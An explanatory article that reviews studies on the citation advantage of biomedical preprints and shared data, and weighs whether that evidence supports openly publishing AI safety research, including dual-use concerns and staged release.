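# The Citation Advantage of Open Biomedical Research and the Case for Publishing AI Safety Research

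## Why would citation counts in biomedicine bear on publishing AI safety research?

Open research means letting anyone read a scientific paper, and often use the data and code behind it, without paying or asking permission. Two common forms in biomedicine are posting a manuscript online before a journal has accepted it and depositing a paper's data in a public archive. Papers shared in either of these ways tend to be cited more than papers shared in neither. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, face similar choices about their manuscripts, data and code, but they also worry that some of what they publish could help someone do damage. The biomedical finding is a good reason for them to publish openly only if several assumptions hold, and those assumptions have little to do with biomedicine.

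### Preprints and shared data

A preprint is a complete manuscript that its authors post publicly before or during peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to criticise a paper before deciding whether to publish it. According to *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints* (Fraser, Mayr and Peters, 2022), review and journal publication take 9 to 18 months on average, depending on the discipline. A preprint lets people read the work in the meantime.

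Physicists began sharing preprints early. Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, the first large preprint server, in 1991, and ran it from a computer under a desk at Los Alamos when it received about ten papers a month. It now also covers mathematics, computer science and several other fields, and it became an independent nonprofit in July 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that speed up research and writing. On October 1, 2026, arXiv tightened its limits on how much each author may submit, but *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) put that month's total at 42,000.

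Biologists took much longer to adopt preprints. In the early 1960s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began mailing unreviewed manuscripts to groups of interested scientists. It stopped in 1966 because journal editors refused to publish anything that had circulated that way. Later attempts also failed, including Nature Precedings, which gathered only 3,447 preprints between 2007 and 2012. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York launched bioRxiv in 2013, and that server lasted. Its co-founder Sever recalls in *The Story behind the Science* (2026) that many biologists thought their subject too messy and competitive to do without the filter of peer review, and that Ginsparg snorted at the idea that physicists were any different. A sister server for clinical research, medRxiv, opened in mid-2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Fraser and colleagues cite figures showing that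 about a quarter of the COVID-19 literature in the pandemic's first ten months appeared as preprints. A nonprofit called openRxiv has run both servers since March 2025 (BMJ Group, *openRxiv launch to sustain and expand preprint sharing*, 2025).

Even so, Sever estimates that only about 12% of biologists post preprints. The citation figures therefore compare papers by a minority who chose to post with papers by a much larger group who did not.

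Preprint servers leave it to journals and readers to judge whether a paper's science is right. Sever, Roeder and colleagues (2019), in *bioRxiv*, describe a two-stage screen in which staff check for plagiarism, spam and incomplete papers, and then an experienced scientist looks for work that is unscientific, off-topic or potentially harmful. Most papers go up within 24 to 48 hours.

Data sharing means making a paper's data available to others, most usefully in a public repository that the paper links to. The NIH's policy on data sharing took effect in January 2023. Ohio State University's *NIH Data Management & Sharing (DMS) Policy*, a guide for researchers, explains that data should be available when the paper comes out or the grant ends, whichever is earlier, and that the policy discourages authors from offering data "by request" only. NIH's *Scientific Data Sharing* supports sharing because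 it lets other scientists check the results, combine several datasets into a stronger analysis, or reuse data that would be hard to collect again. The agency also limits sharing, chiefly to protect the privacy of research participants.

### Citations and the citation advantage

A citation is a reference in one paper to another, and a paper's citation count is the total number of references to it in a database. The count includes these references whether later authors built on the paper, criticized it, or only listed it with others as background.

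The citation advantage of an open practice is the percentage by which citations to papers with that practice exceed citations to comparable papers without it. Suppose that the preprinted articles in some journal averaged 12 citations after three years, and comparable articles in the same journal averaged 10. The citation advantage would be 20%. (These figures are invented.)

The term "citation advantage" does not imply that posting a preprint caused the extra citations. Fraser and colleagues stress that the bioRxiv comparisons are observational, meaning that researchers decided for themselves whether to make their papers open. A well-known laboratory might post more preprints than an obscure one and also attract more citations regardless. Preprinted papers would then show a citation advantage even if posting them early had changed nothing. Reputation here is a confounder, something that makes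 a paper both more likely to be open and more likely to be cited.

### What AI safety researchers produce

AI safety is a broad field, and people disagree about what it includes. Some use the term mainly for work on the risk that very advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a wider meaning, based on a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They sort the risks in those papers into eight kinds. The largest group of papers deals with systems that fail on noisy or unusual inputs. Others deal with adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make a system fail, or with the lack of ways to monitor what a system is doing. Still others deal with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI system would accept correction from its operators.

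AI safety research produces more than papers. Researchers build test sets, collections of questions or tasks that show how a model behaves, and write code for training, testing and monitoring models. Some release model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a trained model on one's own computer. Developers and outside investigators also write incident reports, which describe something that went wrong with an AI system in testing or in use.

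Much AI safety research never passes through a journal. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observe that arXiv is often the first outlet, and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI produce their own research, some of which appears on their websites. Machine learning researchers also publish heavily at conferences. Two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, are central to discussion in parts of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left the forums out of their review and drew most of their papers from two databases of formally published work, so they warn that they may have missed important contributions. Anyone who measures the influence of AI safety research by counting citations in such databases will run the same risk.

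### Dual-use research and operational detail

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. According to *Why don't we share data and code?*, a paper on scientists' archiving habits, the phrase "dual-use dilemma" originally referred to the risk that terrorists might exploit biological data. Biologists now also apply it to less extreme cases, such as data on the locations of animals that poachers want.

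One of those cases shows the difference between publishing a finding and releasing the data behind it, a distinction the rest of the subject depends on. In *Despite Potential Risks African Elephants Do Not Always Avoid Mountaineering*, Teixeira, van der Westhuizen and Shrader published their finding for anyone to read, but withheld the elephants' recorded positions because poachers could use them to find where the animals prefer to be. A scientist who wants the positions has to ask van der Westhuizen and sign an agreement with Ezemvelo KZN Wildlife, a South African conservation agency. This is gated access, the release of material only to approved users, under conditions.

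A poacher can use the coordinates of the slope that elephants favour, but not the general fact that elephants sometimes climb mountains. The coordinates are the operational detail, the part of a work that someone needs to carry it out. *The FrogID dataset*, a paper on frog recordings by Australian volunteers, points out that open location data has already led to the poaching of wildlife.

Authors can also blur operational detail before releasing it. *Quality-checked species records from the German citizen science platform ArtenFinder* describes a public dataset that gives exact coordinates for most sightings, but only the centre of the five-kilometre grid square for threatened or rare species. Such blurring sometimes loses little of scientific value. According to *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution*, some analyses that cover many species remain fully reproducible without species names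 or precise locations, as long as the authors supply the environmental measurements for each site.

In AI safety, the operational detail may be a dataset, code, model weights or an exact procedure. It can be harder to separate from the finding than it was with the elephants. A researcher who reports that a safeguard fails may struggle to convince anyone without indicating how it fails.

### The argument from citations to open publication

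The case for treating the biomedical citation advantage as a reason to publish AI safety research has four steps:

1. Openness causes more citations.
2. The effect carries over to AI safety research.
3. More citations mean more useful uptake. Uptake is actual use of a result, by researchers who build on it or check it, or by developers who adopt it.
4. The added uptake is worth more than the added risk of misuse.

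The conclusion that researchers should publish openly depends on all four claims. If the first is false, and biologists simply post their better papers, then an AI safety researcher would gain no citations by posting a paper, however large the citation difference in biomedicine.

The second step could fail even if the first holds. The bioRxiv studies compare articles that had been preprints with other articles in the same journals, so every paper in the comparison was eventually published. A safety researcher at a company may instead be choosing between arXiv and an internal memo, which differ much more in who can read the work. The biomedical figures do not measure the effect of that difference. If nearly all of an academic safety researcher's competitors already post to arXiv, posting there will not make her paper stand out.

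Citation counts can overstate or understate how much a paper is used. A paper can gain citations without gaining users if the new references are all passing mentions. And an engineer who adopts a published monitoring method at work may never write a paper that cites it.

The fourth step is the one that citation studies cannot test at all, because people who misuse a result do not usually cite it. Citation counts therefore capture part of the benefit of publishing but almost none of the harm. Judging the harm requires estimating the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it.

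A little arithmetic shows how the steps work together. Let *C* be the number of citations that a safety paper would receive without openness, and *A* the citation advantage measured in biomedicine. Let *p* be the share of that advantage that openness really causes, and *t* the share of the effect that carries over to AI safety. If the useful uptake behind each extra citation is worth *w*, and the marginal risk of the release is *R*, then the argument supports publication when

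*C* × *A* × *p* × *t* × *w* > *R*.

Suppose a paper would have had 40 citations anyway, and the citation advantage is 20%. If openness causes half of that advantage and half of the effect carries over to AI safety, the paper gains 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 citations. Two more citations may be enough reason to openly publish a paper with nothing dangerous in it, but they would not justify giving out a working attack. The numbers are again invented, and a real case would be less neat, but a large measured advantage can shrink to very little after two moderate discounts, and there is no benefit if any of the factors is zero.

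If the argument from citation counts fails, safety researchers would still have other reasons to publish. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, argues that openness lets outsiders find errors and reproduce experiments, makes researchers less likely to fall into groupthink, and lets others start work on reducing a harm once they know about it.

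### Publishing in parts

Publishing a machine learning project involves several choices. In guidance for researchers weighing the risks of a release, the Partnership on AI divides a project into five parts that they can release separately and to different degrees: the research insights, the data, the model, the code, and an interface that lets others use the system without holding a copy of it. For example, the organisation says that a version of the training code that runs on a single graphics processor has much less potential for misuse than one that scales easily to hundreds.

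According to the same guidance, withholding part of the work may leave other researchers unable to reproduce the result or build on it. Reproducibility and follow-up work are among the main benefits of openness.

Evidence about preprints bears on whether to post the manuscript, and evidence about data sharing bears on whether to release the materials behind it. A project's paper can therefore pass the four steps while its code fails. But a manuscript is not automatically safe, because a thorough methods section can contain operational detail.

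The parts also differ in how serious a mistake would be. Sever and colleagues explain that bioRxiv removes a paper only in exceptional cases, for legal or biosecurity reasons. If authors withdraw a paper, the server displays a notice in front of it, but the original remains available in the article's history, and outside services have indexed it by then. Authors can post a manuscript now and add the code later, but once they post the code, they have no reliable way to recall the copies.

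## How many more citations do preprinted papers and papers with shared data receive?

In most large studies since 2019, journal articles with a preprint received 19% to 74% more citations than comparable articles without one. Estimates for shared data range from 4% to 69%, with the highest coming from the smallest study. Much of this spread reflects how researchers defined sharing and which other differences between papers they accounted for.

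Most of the studies use regression, a statistical method that estimates how citation counts vary with one feature of a paper while holding other recorded features (called controls) fixed. Controlling for the number of authors, for example, in effect means comparing a preprinted paper by six people with a paper by six people that wasn't preprinted. Regression cannot adjust for confounders that nobody recorded, such as a paper's quality.

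### Preprints in biology

*Releasing a preprint is associated with more attention and citations* (Fu and Hughey, 2019) covers 74,239 research articles published in 39 life-science journals between 2015 and 2018. Of these, 5,405 had first appeared on bioRxiv, typically about six months before journal publication. Fu and Hughey left out journals with fewer than 50 preprinted articles because their estimates would have been unreliable. They also left out multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *PLOS ONE* because some of their articles would never have gone to a biology preprint server.

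They ran a separate regression for each journal, so they compared each article only with others in the same journal. They controlled for the publication date, the number of authors and references, the article's subject, the seniority of the last author (usually the head of the laboratory), and whether any author worked in the United States or at a leading research institution. They then averaged the results across journals. Articles with a preprint had 36% more citations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 30% to 42%. Articles with an author at a leading institution had only about 7% more.

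Getting to 36% takes a step of arithmetic, because the regressions predict the logarithm of an article's citation count. A few papers collect hundreds of citations while most collect a handful, and taking logarithms stops those few from dominating the result. Adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the underlying count by a fixed amount. In Fu and Hughey's model, having a preprint added 0.442 to the base-2 logarithm of the count, so the multiplier is

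2^0.442 = 1.36,

or 36% more citations. The base matters. Someone who took 0.442 for a natural logarithm, the kind most of the later studies use, would get a multiplier of 1.56 and report an advantage of 56%.

In *The relationship between bioRxiv preprints, citations and altmetrics*, Fraser, Momeni and colleagues (2020) found a larger difference. They paired each of 6,875 preprinted articles with a randomly chosen non-preprinted article from the same journal and month. By the end of 2017, the preprinted articles had 45,121 citations and the others had 27,658, a crude advantage of 63.1%.

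The two groups were not alike. About 49% of the preprinted articles had a first author in the United States, compared with 37% of the others, and 27% had a first author at one of the world's top 100 institutions, compared with 17%. One might expect controls for these differences to shrink the gap. Fraser and colleagues controlled for 11 features, including the journal's impact factor (its average citations per recent article), open access, the number of authors, and the seniority, gender, country and institution of the first and last authors. The preprinted articles still had 1.565 times as many citations, a ratio that grew by about 0.3% with each month after publication. That works out to

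1.565 × 1.003^12 = 1.62 after one year, and

1.565 × 1.003^36 = 1.74 after three years.

The three-year figure is the least reliable, because only 262 of the pairs were old enough to have three years of citations. Among those pairs, the preprinted articles averaged 43 citations and the others 16, but the medians were 15 and 9, so a small number of highly cited papers account for much of the gap between the averages. After one year, with 2,744 pairs to compare, the median was two citations in both groups, despite the 62% advantage in total citations.

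This sensitivity to highly cited papers probably explains part of the gap between 36% and 62%. Fraser and colleagues modelled raw citation counts, so one paper with 500 citations can strongly affect their estimate, while Fu and Hughey modelled the logarithms of the counts. Fu and Hughey also controlled for an article's subject within its journal, and their estimates rose modestly when they removed that control. The 36% figure is the better guide to how much a preprint might increase an ordinary paper's citations.

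### Preprints across many fields

Two larger studies cover fields beyond biology, and both estimate that preprinted papers receive about 20% more citations. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) covers 121,999 articles published between 2018 and 2023. About five in six came from the Public Library of Science (PLOS), a nonprofit open-access publisher, and the rest from 1,232 other journals. The articles were mainly biomedical, biological and health research. One in five had a preprint, counting all preprint servers.

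Their controls included the field, the date, the numbers of authors and references, whether the article appeared in a PLOS journal, and the authors' average h-index, a rough measure of reputation. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of her papers have at least ten citations each. With these controls held fixed, preprinted articles had 20.2% more citations.

The other study covers a whole country. The French government tracks how openly researchers in France publish, through a project called the French Open Science Monitor. Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026), in *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations*, a paper first posted in August 2025 and revised the following April, used the monitor's records of publications from 2020 to 2022 with at least one author in France. They matched 576,537 of these to a citation database and had complete enough information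 to include 337,928 in their fullest regression. The coefficient for a preprint was 0.174 on the natural-log scale, which gives

exp(0.174) = 1.19,

or 19% more citations. The figure was 17.7% for journal articles in medical research and 25.3% for those in fundamental biology. The French study controlled for language, type of publication and open access, among other things, but it had no measure of the authors' reputation. Colavizza and colleagues call that its most significant limitation in comparison with their 2024 work.

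The percentages in these two studies need a small correction when citation counts are low. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which means the multiplier applies to the count plus one. This hardly matters for a paper with 50 citations, but the median publication in the French data had two. If a paper would have had two citations without a preprint, the model predicts 3 × 1.19 − 1 = 2.57 citations with a preprint. That is an increase of more than 28%, or about half a citation.

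The control for the authors' h-index may explain why the advantage is 20% here and 36% in Fu and Hughey's journals. To account for differences between authors, Fu and Hughey had only the last author's seniority and the authors' institutions. The years also differ, and by the 2020s having a preprint was less unusual. Colavizza and colleagues suggest that their 2024 figure is lower than earlier ones because they counted preprints from many servers, but this may be a weaker explanation. An appendix to the preprint of *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (2024) gives it little support. Articles from medRxiv, the clinical server, had about a third more citations than articles from bioRxiv, the only server in the two biology studies. If other large servers did at least as well as bioRxiv, including them should not have lowered the average much.

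Fu and Hughey, Fraser and colleagues, and the 2024 study all counted citations to the journal article but not to the preprint itself, so their figures slightly understate what a preprinted paper gains. Fraser and colleagues found only 2,021 citations to preprints that had later become journal articles, compared with 45,121 to the articles.

### Leading medical journals

One recent study appears to contradict the others. *Altmetric Attention Scores and Citations of Published Research With or Without Preprints* (Zissette, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) covered 5,739 research articles from 2022 in 25 high-impact clinical journals, including *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. It reported no difference between articles with and without a preprint, even though by March 2024 the 425 articles with a preprint had a median of 21 citations and the rest had a median of 11.

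The median citation counts, 21 for preprinted articles and 11 for the others, don't isolate the effect of preprinting. They pool all the journals, and some journals attract both more citations and more preprints than others. The topics also differed. Of the 425 preprinted articles, 257 were about COVID-19, a subject that was heavily cited whether or not a paper had a preprint. Among articles on other subjects, the medians were 12 for preprinted articles and 10 for the rest.

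Within each journal, Zissette and colleagues subtracted the median citation count of the articles that had not been preprinted from the median of those that had. Two journals had no preprinted articles, which left 23 differences. The median difference was 8 citations in favour of preprints, but if preprinting made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 31% of the time (P = .31).

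A non-significant result is good evidence of no difference only if the test had enough statistical power, meaning a high probability of detecting a difference large enough to matter. This test had little power because it reduced thousands of articles to 23 numbers and weighted them equally. The figure for *The Lancet Oncology* depends on a single preprinted article and the figure for the *European Heart Journal* on two, yet each counted as much as the figure for *JAMA Network Open*, which had 95. It is the only one of the 25 journals that would have met Fu and Hughey's minimum of 50 preprinted articles.

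The P value is also hard to reconcile with Zissette and colleagues' published counts. In their table of results by journal, the preprinted articles had the higher median in 19 of the 23 journals, and the differences in the other four were small. If preprints made no difference, either group would be about equally likely to have the higher median in each journal, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 0.3% of the time. The signed-rank test they describe also takes the size of each difference into account, so it should have given an even smaller P value.

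The COVID-19 papers are a better reason to doubt that preprinting is associated with more citations in these journals. When Zissette and colleagues excluded those papers, the median within-journal difference was slightly negative, at −1.3 citations. But this comparison includes only 168 preprinted articles in 22 journals, fewer than eight per journal on average. A 20% advantage on a median of ten citations would be two citations, a difference that could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. The letter is therefore weak evidence against a 20% advantage, and somewhat better evidence that the pandemic inflated the raw gap in medicine.

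*A* is the measured citation advantage in the argument from citations to publication. A reasonable value is about 20% for preprints in general and closer to 36% for the biology journals that Fu and Hughey studied.

### Shared data, from 69% to 9%

The oldest estimate for shared data is also the highest. *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate* (Piwowar, Day and Fridsma, 2007) studied 85 cancer trials that used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The microarray data from 41 trials were available online, mostly on the laboratories' own websites. The papers on those 41 trials received 85% of all the citations, about six times as many per paper as the other 44.

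Factors other than data sharing explained most of that sixfold difference. For instance, all 12 trials in the most prestigious journals had shared their data. Piwowar and colleagues found a citation advantage of 69% after controlling for the journal's impact factor, publication date, and whether any author worked in the United States. The confidence interval ran from 18% to 143%, so the data were compatible with anything from a modest advantage to more than double the citations.

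Six years later, *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* (Piwowar and Vision, 2013) examined a much larger sample of 10,555 microarray papers on any subject, about a quarter of which had data in one of the two main public repositories. The larger sample allowed many more controls, including the journal, the number of authors, and the past publications and citations of the first and last authors. With these controls, papers with public data received 9% more citations, with a confidence interval of 5% to 13%.

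They also tried to find out why the estimate had fallen from 69%. They picked out 308 papers resembling those in the 2007 study, applied the same three controls, and found a citation advantage of 47%. When they also controlled for the number of authors and the citation record of the last author, the estimate fell to 18%, with a confidence interval that ran from 17% fewer citations to 66% more.

The 9% figure could be somewhat low. The search for shared datasets finds only about 77% of them, so some papers with public data must have ended up in the comparison group. The advantage also takes time to build. It was about 30% for papers from 2004 and 2005 but smaller for recent ones, and other scientists were most likely to use a dataset when it was three to six years old. A colleague of Piwowar and Vision read 138 citations to papers with shared data and found that 6% came from someone reusing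 the data. Although 6% is a small share, the whole advantage is only 9%, and Piwowar and Vision consider the result consistent with reuse being a major source of the extra citations.

In their review of this literature, *The academic impact of Open Science*, Klebel and colleagues (2025) treat the 2013 paper as the key study on the question. They find it quite convincing that some effect exists, but say the mechanism is unclear.

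### Repositories and data "on request"

Later studies cover many kinds of data, and how they define sharing matters a great deal. *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data* (Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) examined 531,889 articles from the open-access publishers PLOS and BMC. Both publishers had begun to require a data availability statement, a short passage in which authors explain where to find their data. The researchers trained a program to sort these statements into four groups: data not available, data available on request, data in the article or its supplementary files, and data in a repository with a link.

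They then compared citations over the three years after publication, using the 367,836 articles old enough to have a full three years. They controlled for the authors' h-index, the field and the publisher's policy, among other things. The comparison group consisted of articles with no available data or no statement at all. Converting the published coefficients to percentages in the usual way gives these citation advantages:

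| Where the data are | BMC articles | PLOS articles |
|---|---|---|
| Available from the authors on request | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| In the article or its supplementary files | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| In a repository, with a link | 28.7% | 9.3% |

For both publishers, papers that link to a repository have a much larger citation advantage than papers that offer data on request. When Colavizza and colleagues also controlled for the individual journal, only the repository link, of the three options, still had a statistically significant association with more citations.

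Offering data on request might do so little because the data often can't be obtained. Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, asked authors for their data and obtained it for only 42.3% of articles with a statement that data were available on request. The rate for articles without such a statement was 38.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study that counted these statements as data sharing would include many papers whose data nobody can get. Piwowar and colleagues had already declined to count them in 2007.

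The 2020 paper is usually cited for an advantage of "up to 25.36%", which is not in the table above. That figure comes from an unusual conversion of the coefficient. The paper treats exp(0.252) − 1 = 0.287 as a number of extra citations and divides it by 1.13, the average number of citations per article in its data. The conversion that the same group used in later work would have given 28.7%. More importantly, both figures are for BMC articles, and the advantage for PLOS articles was only about a third as large.

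### Why the newest estimates disagree

In a 2024 study by Colavizza and colleagues, putting data in a repository was associated with only 4.3% more citations. Most of the articles they studied were from PLOS, so the fair comparison is with the 9.3% for PLOS in the earlier data, and that gap is modest. PLOS requires nearly all of its authors to share their data in some form, so using a repository distinguishes a PLOS paper less than it would distinguish a paper elsewhere.

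The regression also asked a narrower question than the one in 2020. It included separate terms for whether the authors had shared any data and for whether the data were online or in a supplementary file. The figure of 4.3% is therefore what a repository adds for papers that already share their data in a similar way. Combining all the relevant terms gives a comparison with papers that shared nothing:

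exp(0.002 + 0.010 + 0.042) = 1.055,

or about 5.5%, which is still small.

The French study found that publications with shared data received 14.3% more citations across all fields, 18.8% more in fundamental biology and 34.9% more in medical research. A program searched each publication's text for signs that the authors had used, produced and shared a dataset, and the data did not have to be in a repository to count as shared. The regression had a separate term for producing data, which was associated with about 8% more citations by itself. The 14.3% therefore compares publications whose authors shared the data they produced with publications whose authors produced data but did not share it.

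The different mix of papers is unlikely to fully explain the jump from 4.3% to 14.3%, although the French sample contains much more physics, social science and humanities. Colavizza and colleagues applied the French definitions and a similar model to only the 3,120 publications that appeared in both datasets, and data sharing was still associated with about 16% more citations. The difference must then come largely from some combination of the definition of sharing, the missing control for the authors' reputation and the change of citation database. This check cannot separate their effects.

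The 34.9% figure for medical research deserves particular caution. Colavizza and colleagues speculate that patient data are so costly to prepare for release that researchers share mainly the most valuable datasets, such as those from important clinical trials. If so, some of the 34.9% reflects which datasets researchers choose to share. The model behind the figure also has no measure of who the authors are. Adjusting for just the number of authors and one author's citation record lowered Piwowar and Vision's estimate from 47% to 18%.

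In the broader studies of data sharing that have either strong controls or strong samples, *A* is between about 5% and 15%. Higher values apply to particular publishers, years and fields. On this evidence, offering to send the data on request brings few or no extra citations, at least in PLOS journals.

### Code, and several practices together

There is less evidence on sharing code. In the 2024 study, Colavizza and colleagues found no significant citation advantage for the 12% of articles that shared code. They suggest that people outside fields like computer science may link to the code instead of citing the paper. The French study, with a larger and more varied sample, found 13.5% more citations for publications that shared software, though only 8,331 of its publications did so.

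Researchers often adopt several of these practices at once, and the French study gives a combined figure of 46.8% for a publication with a preprint, shared data and shared software. That number is the sum of the separate advantages:

19% + 14.3% + 13.5% = 46.8%.

But in a model of this kind it is the logarithms that add up, and so the percentages have to multiply. The combined coefficient is 0.174 + 0.134 + 0.127 = 0.435, and

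exp(0.435) = 1.54,

so the model actually predicts about 54% more citations. The 2024 study makes the same slip when it reports 24.5% for a preprint together with repository data. The correct figure is 1.202 × 1.043 = 1.254, or 25.4%. The error is small there because one of the two advantages is small.

Multiplying the increases is correct only if each practice is associated with the same percentage increase whether or not the others are present. The appendix to *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* tests this for preprints and repository data, and finds no sign that papers with both receive more or fewer citations than the product predicts. Colavizza and colleagues warn against relying on the combined French figure because it has the weaknesses of all three estimates.

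### PLOS's part in the research

PLOS, which promotes open science, was involved in much of this work. It funded both the 2024 study and the French one, and took part in their design, analysis and writing. Three of the 2024 paper's seven authors and two of the French paper's three were PLOS employees. The papers disclose this. The 2020 paper also lists PLOS among its authors' affiliations, along with Springer Nature, which owns BMC.

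PLOS asks authors to share their data, so it would presumably like to show that sharing increases citations. But the 2024 results showed an advantage of only 4.3% for data in a repository and none for code. The researchers have also released their data and code, so outsiders can rerun the analyses with different controls. The preprint figures do not depend on PLOS. Fu and Hughey, who worked at Vanderbilt University, and Fraser and colleagues, who worked at German research institutes with a grant from the German government, both found a larger preprint advantage than the studies that PLOS funded.

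## Does openness cause the extra citations?

Openness probably causes some of the extra citations, but nobody has shown how many. In randomised trials, researchers have made randomly chosen journal articles free to read or publicised them, but posting a preprint differs from both. There is some direct evidence for shared data, because a reader can check whether a later paper used the data.

### How an advantage can arise without any effect

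Suppose that some trait, such as a famous senior author, doubles the number of citations a paper receives. Half of preprinted papers have the trait, but only a quarter of other papers do. If a paper without the trait gets one citation, the averages are

preprinted papers: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

other papers: 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25.

Preprinted papers therefore have a 20% citation advantage (1.5/1.25 = 1.20), about the same as in the two largest studies, even though posting had no effect on citations. A regression would show this false advantage unless it controlled for the trait.

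By the same arithmetic, a hidden trait that doubles citations would have to occur in, for example, 70% of preprinted papers and 25% of the rest to produce the 36% advantage that Fu and Hughey found (1.70/1.25 = 1.36). The traits that researchers have measured are more evenly spread between the two groups. In the 2020 study of bioRxiv articles by Fraser, Momeni and colleagues, 27% of preprinted articles and 17% of the others had a first author at a top-100 institution. Even if that affiliation doubled citations, it would explain an advantage of only about 9%. In Fu and Hughey's journals, articles from leading institutions had only 7% more citations, and an effect of that size would explain an advantage of less than 1%.

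So elite affiliations cannot explain much of the gap. Explaining it would take a hidden trait with a far larger effect, or several traits with smaller effects that add up.

### The rival explanations

Open papers may get more citations because authors put their best work online as a "trophy", a possibility Eysenbach (2006) raised in *Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles*. None of the main preprint studies could control for this. Eysenbach also pointed out that cause and effect might be reversed, if authors upload a paper because many people ask for it. That is less of a worry for preprints, which usually appear before anyone has had a chance to cite the work.

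Stronger authors may also post more preprints. A survey, *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour* (2025), found that the best predictor of posting preprints was the number of journal articles a researcher had recently published. Prolific researchers have more manuscripts to post, so this does not show that they post a larger share of them. But prolific researchers may well also attract more citations per paper.

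Controls for this second kind of self-selection vary in quality. The first version of Fu and Hughey's paper covered 26 journals and found an advantage of 31%, but it had no data about authors, and one of the journal's reviewers objected. The published version added author controls, covered 39 journals, and found an advantage of 36%. The advantage evidently persisted with the controls, although the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different sets of journals.

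*An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* has the best measure of reputation, the average h-index of a paper's authors, and controlled for it. Doubling that average was associated with about 9% more citations (2^0.119 = 1.09). At that rate, preprinting authors would need an h-index more than four times as high as other authors' for reputation to explain a 20% advantage. However, the measure was rough, because it came from a single collection of open-access papers and treated authors with the same full name as one person. Errors of this kind make reputation look less important than it is and leave part of its influence uncontrolled.

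The French study found almost the same preprint advantage without any measure of author or journal reputation, but this similarity does not establish that reputation hardly matters. When Colavizza and colleagues ran the French model on publications that appear in both datasets, the advantage was 28%, with a confidence interval of roughly 19% to 38%. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether leaving out reputation inflates the advantage.

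Journal prestige is easier to control for. Papers in leading journals attract more citations, so if researchers who publish in those journals also post more preprints, the effect of prestige can be mistaken for an effect of preprints. The two biology studies avoided this by comparing articles within the same journal. The 2024 study could adjust only for publication in PLOS journals, and in *PLOS ONE* in particular.

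Funding could explain some of the extra citations, because grant-winning projects have already been chosen over others and many funders require their researchers to publish openly. None of the four studies controlled for it. For preprints, these requirements are probably a small part of the problem. In a survey of bioRxiv authors, 77% disagreed that they had needed to post to comply with a funder's policy. Well-funded laboratories might still do work that attracts more citations and post more of it. The problem is more serious for shared data, since funders such as the NIH require sharing.

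The main studies also did not measure self-promotion. One of Fu and Hughey's reviewers suggested that authors who like preprints might "just happen to be more active on Twitter". They might also give more talks and send their papers to more colleagues.

The early-view effect is different, because posting really does cause it. A preprint gives a paper a head start. Suppose that a paper gathers four citations a year from the day people can read it, and that a preprint brings that day forward by six months. One year after journal publication, the preprinted paper has six citations and an identical paper without a preprint has four, an advantage of 50%. After five years the totals are 22 and 20, an advantage of 10%. (Leaving out citations to the preprint itself reduces the head start but does not remove it, because someone who reads a preprint in March may cite the journal version in November.)

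Another of Fu and Hughey's reviewers proposed a test based on this pattern. If the advantage comes only from a head start, it should be largest for recent articles and fade as they age. In the 2020 bioRxiv study, the advantage slowly grew instead. This is evidence against a pure head start, but not strong evidence, because the study's oldest articles were few and came from bioRxiv's first users, who may have been unusual.

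### What authors say about the papers they post

Fraser and colleagues tried to test for self-selection of papers by surveying authors. In early 2020 they emailed 24,633 people who had posted preprints on bioRxiv, and 1,444 (5.9%) completed the survey. The most useful answers came from those who had posted only some of their recent journal articles as preprints, because they could compare the two sets of articles.

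Respondents were asked about articles on which they had been the corresponding author, and 43% disagreed that the ones they had posted were of higher scientific quality than their others. Similar shares disagreed that the posted articles were more novel (40%), had more value to society (42%) or had appeared in journals with higher impact factors (44%). More respondents disagreed with each statement than agreed. Yet 43.5% said they had expected the posted articles to receive more citations, and 69% said they had expected people to share them more widely online.

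These answers fit together if authors believe that posting itself attracts readers. Most said they posted to share their findings faster and make more people aware of them. Some may also have read the earlier studies of the citation advantage, as Fraser and colleagues suggest. But the expectation could equally reflect selection. An author may post a paper because its subject is fashionable, without thinking it better science than her other work. One respondent described posting articles on "very pressing and hot topics" so that others could cite them quickly.

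The written comments suggest that authors' decisions about which articles to post as preprints often had little to do with the articles themselves. The most common explanation, given in 39% of comments on the difference between posted and unposted articles, was that the author had not known about preprints earlier or that preprints had not yet become normal in the field. Others mentioned a co-author who objected, or a fear that competitors would publish first. A few did select by importance, but in opposite directions. One skipped preprints for "some of the less impactful papers", while another would hold back only material good enough for *Nature* or *Science*.

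Fraser and colleagues conclude that selection by authors does not strongly influence the citation advantage. The survey supports only the weaker claim that it is unlikely that most authors deliberately post their best work. Fewer than half of respondents denied that their posted papers were better, and the rest agreed or took no position. A minority who choose by quality could still produce part of a 20% gap. People who answer a survey about preprints are also probably more enthusiastic about them than most, and few people like to say that they held back their weaker papers.

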